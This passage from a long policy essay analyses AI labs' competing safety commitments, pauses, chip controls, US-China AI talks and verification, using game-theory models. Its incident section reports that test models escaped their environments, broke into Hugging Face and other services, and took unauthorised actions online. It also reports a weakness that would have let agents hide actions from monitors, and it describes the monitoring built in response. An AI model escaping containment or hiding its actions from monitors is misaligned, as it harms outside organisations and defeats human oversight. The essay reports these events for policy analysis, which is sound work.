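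Google DeepMind's text fits this distinction. Rivals' safeguards are a factor in its test for the risk that people will misuse a released model, but its equivalent test for models that could automate AI research does not mention them. OpenAI's clause also covers self-improving AI, but its condition about overall risk should rule out most such cases if OpenAI applies it honestly.

These clauses have no effect while every lab stays careful. Suppose safeguards run from 0 to 10 and all the labs are at 8. If one lab then releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3, and so could any other lab with the same clause. The promises are stable as long as no lab weakens its safeguards first, as in the assurance game, but one careless lab can free all the others from them.

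### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment applied whatever other labs did, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced it with narrower promises. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update so far.

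The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers of models that could automate AI research be able to stop even the most capable states from stealing them. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research projects and keep logs of all critical development work. It also publishes safety goals and grades itself against them, and it publishes reports on its models' risks and sends some of these reports to outside reviewers.

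Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem", because the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and serve the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic (2026) also presents the new version as a way to keep what had worked in more than two years under the policy and to make its decisions more transparent.

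Anthropic's argument makes a stronger case that pausing alone would hurt Anthropic than that it would make everyone less safe. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint made a catastrophe less likely, even though it nearly eliminated that lab's chance of winning the prize. A lone pause would leave the world less safe, as Anthropic fears, only if the research and influence Anthropic lost would have protected everyone else more than the pause did, and nobody has measured whether that is true.

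In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The complaint has some force, because a promise that lapses when competition intensifies gives little protection when people most need it.

Still, a conditional promise gives a competitor a reason to be careful if it expects Anthropic to match its care. A competitor that expects Anthropic to pause regardless can take the lead without giving anything up. The promise works only if Anthropic can see what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. The promise also requires strong evidence about *all* the competitors with highly capable models, so one secretive lab could prevent it from taking effect.

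### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI established only after an investigation that its own models had caused it. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

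Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions in tests for which the company had deliberately removed their usual cyber safeguards, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. In one case, an outside firm's test environment gave a model internet access by mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute separately reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. By mid-August, every major AI lab had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

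Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and no control over how well OpenAI guarded its models, but it had to clean up after the incident. In the terms of the first section, this was an externality, although the incident also harmed OpenAI by delaying its research.

Both labs then made substantial repairs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described stronger barriers between the company's research systems and the internet, and continuous tests of those barriers. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting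 its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had never monitored the model that escaped.

Anthropic built a similar system, which blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human, according to Fortune (2026). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also dealt with more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems by the end of November, and was moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work.

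These repairs should make another break-in by the same lab less likely. But Hugging Face is exposed to every lab that tests capable agents. Suppose four labs each have an independent 20 per cent chance of breaking into some outside company in a given year. The chance of at least one break-in that year is then 59 per cent. If one lab made its own tests perfectly safe, the chance would still be 49 per cent. That lab would pay the whole cost of its monitoring, and most of the outside companies' risk would remain.

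A lab cannot fix the test environments that its competitors use. If several labs hire the same contractor for testing, one mistake by the contractor can expose outsiders to all of those labs' models. A lab that discovers the mistake can move its own tests elsewhere, but outsiders remain exposed to the other labs' models unless it tells those labs or the contractor what went wrong.

A lab that finds a flaw in shared software can sometimes help everyone who uses it. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many popular web programs use. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not issued a new version. After OpenAI told them about the flaw, they released one that every user could install.

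Anthropic is gradually replacing third-party software components with its own, which may well make the company safer but is less helpful to others. The flaws in the old components remain for everyone else who uses them, and Anthropic will have fewer occasions to find and report them.

Competitors also have trouble checking whether a fix worked. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

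### What stopped, and who followed

OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their work twice in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's second pause followed a September incident in which a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. Anthropic said its November delay did not result from an incident.

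| Lab and month | What stopped | How long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Trial-and-error training of its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Training resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer |
| Anthropic, August | Some AI training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Most of the work had resumed by 1 September, with new safeguards |
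| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred |
| Anthropic, November | The first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks | On hold until January or later, while smaller research continues |

According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI's August slowdown might be the first time a frontier lab has publicly held back a model specifically because of cyber risks. OpenAI reported that meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its frontier research. Such expensive decisions are better evidence of a lab's concern than a published promise.

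But the pauses were partial, even where OpenAI's framework seemed to call for a complete stop. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused many Astra projects but let those that met its new requirements continue. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and said it would release the model with stronger safeguards. In November, it released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

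This is arguably consistent with the framework, because OpenAI promises to halt development only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it decides what is adequate. The threshold seems to have usefully forced the company to write and apply stricter rules, but it did not keep a Critical model off the market for long.

There is little sign that labs slowed down because a rival had. OpenAI paused in August in response to its own incidents, and when it announced the pause, Anthropic responded that its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one. OpenAI later said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' statements. This suggests OpenAI did not think its rivals had stopped too.

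On November 30, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic had delayed model training. Within hours, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but reports of its statement mention no new pause. As of early December, OpenAI is training its most advanced models again, and Anthropic's next big training run is delayed until January.

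An 11-day pause is a poor test of whether rivals would follow a longer one. Competitors need time to learn of a pause, believe it and change their own plans. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so a rival that had decided to wait for OpenAI could have lost three weeks. Companies that want others to match their restraint would have to report much faster both when they pause and when they resume.

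### Does safety pay for itself?

Some people think labs can be careful without falling behind their competitors, because customers prefer safe products and a good reputation attracts investors and staff. Other labs would then copy what succeeds, in what these people call a "race to the top". If they are right, competition could make the industry safer without an agreement or a law.

The best evidence suggests that labs copy one another. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, although most had no competitor forcing them to. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its safety reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework helped shape OpenAI's criteria for choosing which dangers to track. The two labs' new monitoring systems are also alike, but both labs had just had incidents of their own and might have built the systems anyway.

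Labs can also copy loopholes. In February 2025, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause on rivals, and in February 2026, Anthropic made its pledge to delay depend on competitors. This sequence does not prove imitation, since all three companies face the same pressure. Google DeepMind has since dropped the warning from its overview, but it still states that some of its measures will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

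Customers will pay for safety that protects them, but they have less reason to pay for precautions that protect a company such as Hugging Face during a test they know nothing about. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security researchers, which makes a safeguard part of the service, but those customers are buying a powerful tool for finding flaws. OpenAI's own staff used it to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, the browser's developer, has begun to fix them.

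Investors have had mixed reactions to the idea of a slowdown. AI shares fell in September after several lab leaders called for one, and Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argued that the market's reaction was a strong incentive against slowing down. However, Anthropic's shares rose 16 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. A broker had also recommended the shares that day, and Anthropic had just joined a major stock-market index, so nobody can tell how much the delay contributed to the rise, but it did not drive investors away.

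A slower pace might even suit the labs. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the labs spend less on the race. A lab that slowed down alone would save money but risk losing customers to a better model. If every lab slowed down, each could save money without that risk, so Albergotti's argument supports a common rule better than it supports relying on competition.

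The companies do not claim that competition will be enough. Anthropic's Dario Amodei says that only a law can ensure that all the labs comply, and OpenAI warns that without common rules, cautious companies will lose to reckless ones. Both companies might benefit from rules that burden smaller competitors, so what they say does not settle the question. But Anthropic's policy also suggests that competition is not enough. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

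## What do states' separate policies leave unsolved?

Unlike a lab, a government can bind every competitor on its territory at once. If it requires all its labs to test their models before release, no lab falls behind a local rival by testing. But a government's authority mostly ends at its border, and many of the dangers from AI cross borders. How much a government can do alone depends on where a danger starts and whom it harms.

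| Where the danger starts | Example | What the government can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| At home, harming people at home | A faulty AI system in a local hospital | Test it, have it repaired or ban it |
| At home, harming people abroad | A local lab's agent breaks into a foreign company | The same, though foreigners get most of the benefit |
| Abroad, in a product sold at home | A foreign chatbot that helps local fraudsters | Set conditions for its sale |
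| Abroad, with nothing sold at home | An agent that escapes from a foreign lab | Strengthen its own defences, restrict the lab's supplies or negotiate |

Suppose one country's labs have a 6 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would affect everyone, and labs elsewhere have an independent 4 per cent chance. The country's total risk is then just under 10 per cent a year. A strict law that cut the domestic risk to 1 per cent would be well worth having, because it would cut the total to about 5 per cent. But even a perfect law would leave the 4 per cent risk from foreign labs. A country with few frontier labs can reduce its risk even less through its own laws, because most of that risk comes from abroad.

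Governments can also protect likely victims. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US Treasury had worked with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses that new AI models might exploit, and would move on to smaller banks. This makes American banks harder to rob, but a thief with the same model can still target banks in other countries.

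### Slowing a rival's supply of chips

The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced AI chips but allows some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200, VOA reported. One gap in the restrictions has been that a Chinese lab can rent a chip in another country and use it over the internet. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported that the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that a rule further limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

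Chip controls are one of the few tools a state has against AI development abroad. If they work, they delay a rival's most capable models and lengthen the American lead, but they don't make any lab more careful. An American lab could use the extra time for safety work or to get further ahead.

The race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman roughly illustrates the trade-off, although it describes research teams rather than states. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, or how much it minds losing. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 60 per cent. If controls increase the lead to 0.4 and change nothing else, safety rises to 80 per cent. But if they also worsen relations enough to raise enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 50 per cent. Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China, so the model cannot show whether the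 controls help.

The controls may also become less effective over time. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", but added that China would make its own if American companies did not sell it chips, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. Whatever its purpose, that restriction could help with safety by keeping more of the world's computing power within American jurisdiction.

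### Rules for those who sell in Europe or New York

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers its AI in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. A lab that sells one model worldwide may find it easiest to follow these rules everywhere, which would also protect people in other countries.

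A lab can respond to the EU AI Act by releasing a model later in Europe, or not at all. The Act has little power over a model that a foreign lab trains and uses only inside its own offices abroad. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before any customer had bought them. The Act also exempts AI built solely for military use.

The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the EU's AI Act, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Most of the harm from such systems is local. A faulty system that rejects a job applicant in Lyon harms her regardless of the rules in Shanghai, and the EU could have protected her without any other state's help. The delay therefore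 weakened the EU's law mainly where acting alone works best.

American states have less power than the European Union, but they too can set conditions on access to their customers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Few labs would give up New York's customers to avoid a reporting duty, so such a law can influence labs with no office in the state.

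New York's RAISE Act sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the higher fine is less than 0.6 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. The fines are unlikely to deter carelessness by themselves, because a lab could easily gain more than $3 million by releasing a major model a month early. The Act is likely to do more good through the information it produces. However, New York cannot use it to inspect a lab in China, and the state has no power to make a treaty.

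### Did fear of losing business weaken the rules?

People often claim that governments weaken AI rules for fear of losing companies to other places. This is plausible, but a weak rule is not evidence of it, because legislators may have doubted that a stricter one was worthwhile. Better evidence would be an official's statement that competition was the reason, or a rule that was weakened after a company threatened to leave.

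Trump has given rivalry with China as his reason for opposing AI regulation. When he agreed to an AI alert system with Xi in September 2026, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). KJZZ described him as adamant until November that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China to lead. He used a similar argument in his December 2025 executive order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He might have opposed regulation even without a Chinese rival.

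Commercial pressure works differently on the chip controls. Nvidia loses sales when the government blocks exports, and Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, argued for selling to China, as did Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The administration licensed some sales, and The Daily Signal reported that about ten Chinese companies had been cleared to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Fear of losing business may explain the licences, but Lutnick and Huang could also have persuaded Trump that sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

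Europe is a more doubtful case. The European Commission presented the Omnibus as a way to simplify rules and help European companies compete, which fits the claim. But the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late, and enforcing a rule before anyone knows how to meet it would be hard to defend. That alone could well explain the delay.

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act with maximum fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final amounts. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the changes after the industry lobbied against the bill. The changes also brought the law closer to California's, which makes it easier for companies to comply with both. The lobbying may have worked, but these events are not evidence that state officials expected a lab to leave.

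Companies use this argument. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that OpenAI told the US government some copyright rules would damage the country's prospects against China. This shows that a foreign rival is useful to a company that wants fewer rules. The strongest evidence that competition has held rules back therefore concerns the contest between nations, and the only evidence linking that contest to a particular decision is Trump's own words.

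### The case for a national race

Many American officials think the country should try to build the most powerful AI before China does. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended acquiring AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Bessent said America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

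Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose this view, break the case for it into four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while others lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.
- A country's safety and prosperity depend heavily on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

If all four are true, a country that holds back could end up living under a rival's rule. Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, so it is better to have it early. They also argue that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety work. And if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a small lead could become a very large one.

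The case for racing to develop AI is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because a government could believe that racing carries a serious risk of catastrophe and still prefer it to near-certain domination by an enemy.

### The case against it

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument, and argue that racing would still be a mistake, even for the likely winner. They list five ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI systems with the wrong goals could seize power. A person or group in control of AGI could use it to dominate everyone else. A country that feared falling behind could start a war to stop its rival. Repeated disruptions could add up until society broke down. People could also gradually hand over control to AI systems because their competitors were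 doing the same. Technical work on making AI follow its users' intentions directly addresses only the first danger.

AI could make war more likely even if AGI is never built. It could help one country locate another's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, which would make a surprise attack more tempting. Fast autonomous weapons could strike the systems a country needs to retaliate. A government that feared losing its weapons in this way would have less time to decide whether a warning was real. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so both sides could go to war thinking they were likely to win. The paper also reports that some experts are less worried, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect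 a nuclear deterrent even from superintelligent AI.

Racing would also make safety work less useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability helps only if someone can stop the model's development or release. If a race doubled the speed of progress, researchers would have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next arrived. Slower progress would still give researchers the advanced models that some argue safety research needs, only later and with more time to learn from each one. Speed is an even bigger problem for laws and treaties, because AI assistants cannot make a parliament deliberate twice as fast.

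Winning the race may also bring less advantage than states expect. A country might need to be many generations ahead to dominate its rivals, and such a lead would be difficult to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that labs are generally thought to reach only the second or third of five security levels, while stopping the most capable states from stealing a model requires the fifth. A country about to lose could also attack its rival's data centres. If AI's self-improvement did make a large lead possible, it would also raise the chance that nobody remained in control of the winning system.

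They express the argument in four versions of a payoff table. The scores below are for one country, and the other country's are the same.

| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
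| After doubting the prize | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | A tie if the rival holds back |
| After counting the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Greater danger alone does not change a government's choice. In the second version, racing still scores one point more than holding back, whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third version. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it never scores less than holding back and scores more if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Their conclusion therefore depends on the last step, which raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because the two countries could cooperate on safety and become less likely to fight. They do not estimate how likely such cooperation is.

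They also warn that only the order of the scores means much. That order is enough to identify an assurance game, but not to work out how much trust mutual restraint requires. If mutual restraint scores 5, a country should hold back when it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one-third. If it scores 3.5, that chance must be above two-thirds. Both are assurance games, but a government that saw a 50 per cent chance of its rival holding back would hold back in the first and race in the second.

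### If the rival will race anyway

The hardest case for opponents of racing is a rival that cannot be persuaded to stop. VOA reported that US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the United States paused and China carried on, the United States would be in the worst position in the table.

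Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. They also acknowledge that a catastrophe might be much worse than a rival's victory, which would make holding back more attractive.

Whether a country should join an AI race depends partly on how bad it thinks domination by its rival would be. Suppose it rates the harm from a catastrophe at 100 and the harm from winning the race at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if only its rival races and 30 per cent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a rival racing alone wins, while two racers have an equal chance of winning. Joining therefore raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and lowers the chance of domination by the rival from 80 to 35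 per cent. The country should stay out if it rates the harm from domination below about 22, and join if it rates it higher. Two governments that agreed on every risk could still make different choices because one thought life under its rival more tolerable.

Some researchers think threats could restrain states that don't trust one another. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025 that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about this. Sabotage could delay such projects, but better algorithms would gradually reduce the need for large data centres, leaving less to attack. Deterrence is also supposed to prevent war, but a state that wrongly suspected a secret project might bomb a data centre and start one.

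### Is there a race to superintelligence at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance and risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that China is not pursuing a race to AGI. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no support for such a race in China's public statements or in public evidence about investment and the concentration of resources. They agreed in 2025 that no race was under way, noting that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced models, researchers were still moving between countries, and companies were letting anyone download many leading models for free. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

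Trump talks as though he disagrees. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November he described the United States and China as the only leading players, with America ahead, and said "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI, or "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI). The congressional commission's call for a new Manhattan Project also assumed a contest that America could lose.

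The two sides partly mean different things by "race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country is racing only if reaching AGI first is the main aim of its AI policy. China can compete hard in chips, robots and military software without meeting that definition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. This is good reason to worry about a crisis over Taiwan, but it is not evidence that Beijing is trying to build superintelligence.

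The public evidence favours Ó hÉigeartaigh's position. But his case rests partly on the absence of signs that China is racing, and a government with a secret programme would try to hide them. His evidence also dates from 2025, and policies can change quickly. A Chinese race is therefore neither established nor impossible.

A government's beliefs about its rival can help start a race. If Washington thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma and Beijing thinks it is in an assurance game, Washington will race and Beijing will have good reason to follow. A government that thinks its rival has not started racing has a chance to prevent this, but it loses that chance if it announces that winning is everything.

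China's interests may also differ from those in the payoff table, which gives both countries the same scores. A country that expects to lose an all-out race has more to gain from stopping it, so if China sees itself as behind, it may favour limits on the most advanced AI for that reason alone. American officials would then have some reason to question whether a Chinese proposal was about safety, although the same proposal could serve both safety and China's competitive interests.

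### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi first publicly agreed to hold regular AI talks when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what either side would have to tell the other.

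In a speech on 10 November, whose prepared text the Treasury released, Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He said the aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

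The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding.

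| Subject | Where it appears | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | White House fact sheet, September | What the talks should produce |
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Which incidents, and how much each side must disclose |
| Sharing of testing methods | Bessent's prepared speech, November | Which methods, and whether either side must use them |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's television interview, November | Which decisions, and what counts as involvement |
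| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters, November | Almost everything |

The dialogue between the US and China came without a commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" AI, and Xi's reported remarks were about safety and human control rather than the pace of development. After the September agreement, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

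A channel for reporting AI incidents could still be valuable, because even rivals in a prisoner's dilemma over the speed of development can have a common interest in avoiding an accidental war. If an American lab's agent escaped and broke into Chinese power stations, Beijing might reasonably take this for an attack by the US government. A prompt call explaining what had happened and how to stop the agent would help both countries, and neither would have to slow its AI development.

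A government can only report what it knows. After the Hugging Face break-in, the US government could not have alerted other governments until OpenAI had traced the attack to its own models and told officials. New York's 72-hour reporting rule would help, but those reports go to the state, so someone would still have to pass them to the federal government. A domestic reporting duty makes an international channel more useful, and vice versa.

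Governments may also hesitate to use the channel, because admitting that an AI system has escaped reveals a weakness and perhaps a capability the rival did not know about. The fewer details the two sides have settled beforehand, the more easily an embarrassed official can decide that an incident does not qualify.

The understanding on military decisions has a similar weakness. If each side interprets it in its own way, neither will have much confidence that the other is keeping it. An officer with twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision, but is unlikely to notice a mistake. Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union built a system to help automate nuclear retaliation, and that a weaker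 state might be tempted to build a similar one.

### What a state would have to check

An agreement to slow down would need much more information than the incident channel provides. Each state would have to know how many advanced chips the other has, what it is using them for, and what the resulting models can do. It would also have to be fairly sure that it knew about all of the other's large data centres.

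Chips are the easiest part of AI development to monitor, because training a frontier model takes many of them, in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a good chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A run at the limit would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site would need about 40 megawatts, as much as a small town. Satellites can find buildings of that size, and records of electricity use and chip sales can help identify them.

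The same limit becomes harder to enforce as methods improve. If researchers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the calculations, anyone breaking the limit would need only 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts, and a facility of that size would look much like an ordinary data centre. The training run would also be well within the legal limit, so the limit would have to change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect frontier AI to keep needing large and fairly visible clusters of chips, but they acknowledge that better algorithms could make monitoring harder. A state could also spread its training over several sites.

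A state can know where another state's chips are without knowing how they are used. A data centre that trains a new model looks much the same from above as one that answers customers' questions. Even someone inside might struggle to tell them apart, because trial-and-error training, like serving customers, requires a model to produce enormous numbers of answers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) therefore considers inspections, chips that report their own location or use, and methods that need no permission, such as satellite images. These methods would work better together, but the stronger ones require the other state's consent.

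Inspections could also expose technical secrets. To confirm that a model is below an agreed level, inspectors might need to see how it works, which would help their own country copy it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a central obstacle and say researchers need ways to show compliance without revealing secrets. Until such methods exist, a state might refuse inspections even if it intended to keep the agreement, and its rival could not tell this refusal from an attempt to cheat.

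The models are the hardest part to check. Evaluations of a model's abilities are imprecise, and a state could show inspectors a weaker model than its best. The dialogue's planned exchange of testing methods could help the two countries agree on what makes a good test. But neither would have to let the other test anything, so neither would learn from the exchange whether the other was being careful.

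On present evidence, the United States and China could probably detect a very large new data centre in each other's territory, but could not confirm what was being trained there or how safely. This might be enough for a limited agreement, such as a cap on the size of the largest data centres, but would not be enough for a promise to stop at a particular level of capability. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that monitoring need not be perfect, provided that it detects cheating before the cheater gains a worthwhile lead. A data centre takes many months to build, so the other side should have time to respond, but a new algorithm running on existing chips might give no warning.

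American chip policy affects how much Washington knows about China's computing power. When a Chinese company buys an American chip under licence, the US government has a record of the sale, but it has none when the company smuggles a chip in or buys one made in China. A ban that pushed China towards its own chips could slow its labs for some years and leave Washington knowing less about what they had afterwards. Washington would know more if it allowed sales with conditions on location and inspection, but those sales would give a rival more computing power.

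Detection also has to lead to some consequence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to stop a major power from racing, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The United States already withholds its best chips from China, so it cannot threaten to cut them off, but it could offer to relax the controls if China accepted inspections. Neither government has publicly proposed such a trade.

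## Why does the public find it hard to act on AI risk?

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an October poll in which 64 per cent said development was too fast and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But Congress has passed no law that would make AI labs slow down.

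One explanation, from Olson's theory, is that people have less incentive to act on a shared interest as their group grows. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) compares two firms that want a tax loophole with a million people who share some other interest. Each firm gets half of whatever its lobbying wins for the pair, while each of the million gets a millionth of what their own effort wins for the group. In very large groups, which Olson called latent, the incentive disappears. He observed that no major country has a consumer organisation that most consumers belong to.

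Suppose a safety law would be worth $100 to each of 100 million adults and would cost three labs $1 billion each. The public would gain $10 billion and the labs would lose $3 billion, so the law is worth passing. A lab that spends $10 million to cut the law's chances by 2 percentage points saves an expected $20 million. If a citizen spends $50 supporting the law and buys influence at the same rate, her spending is worth an expected $1,000 to the public but only a thousandth of a cent to her.

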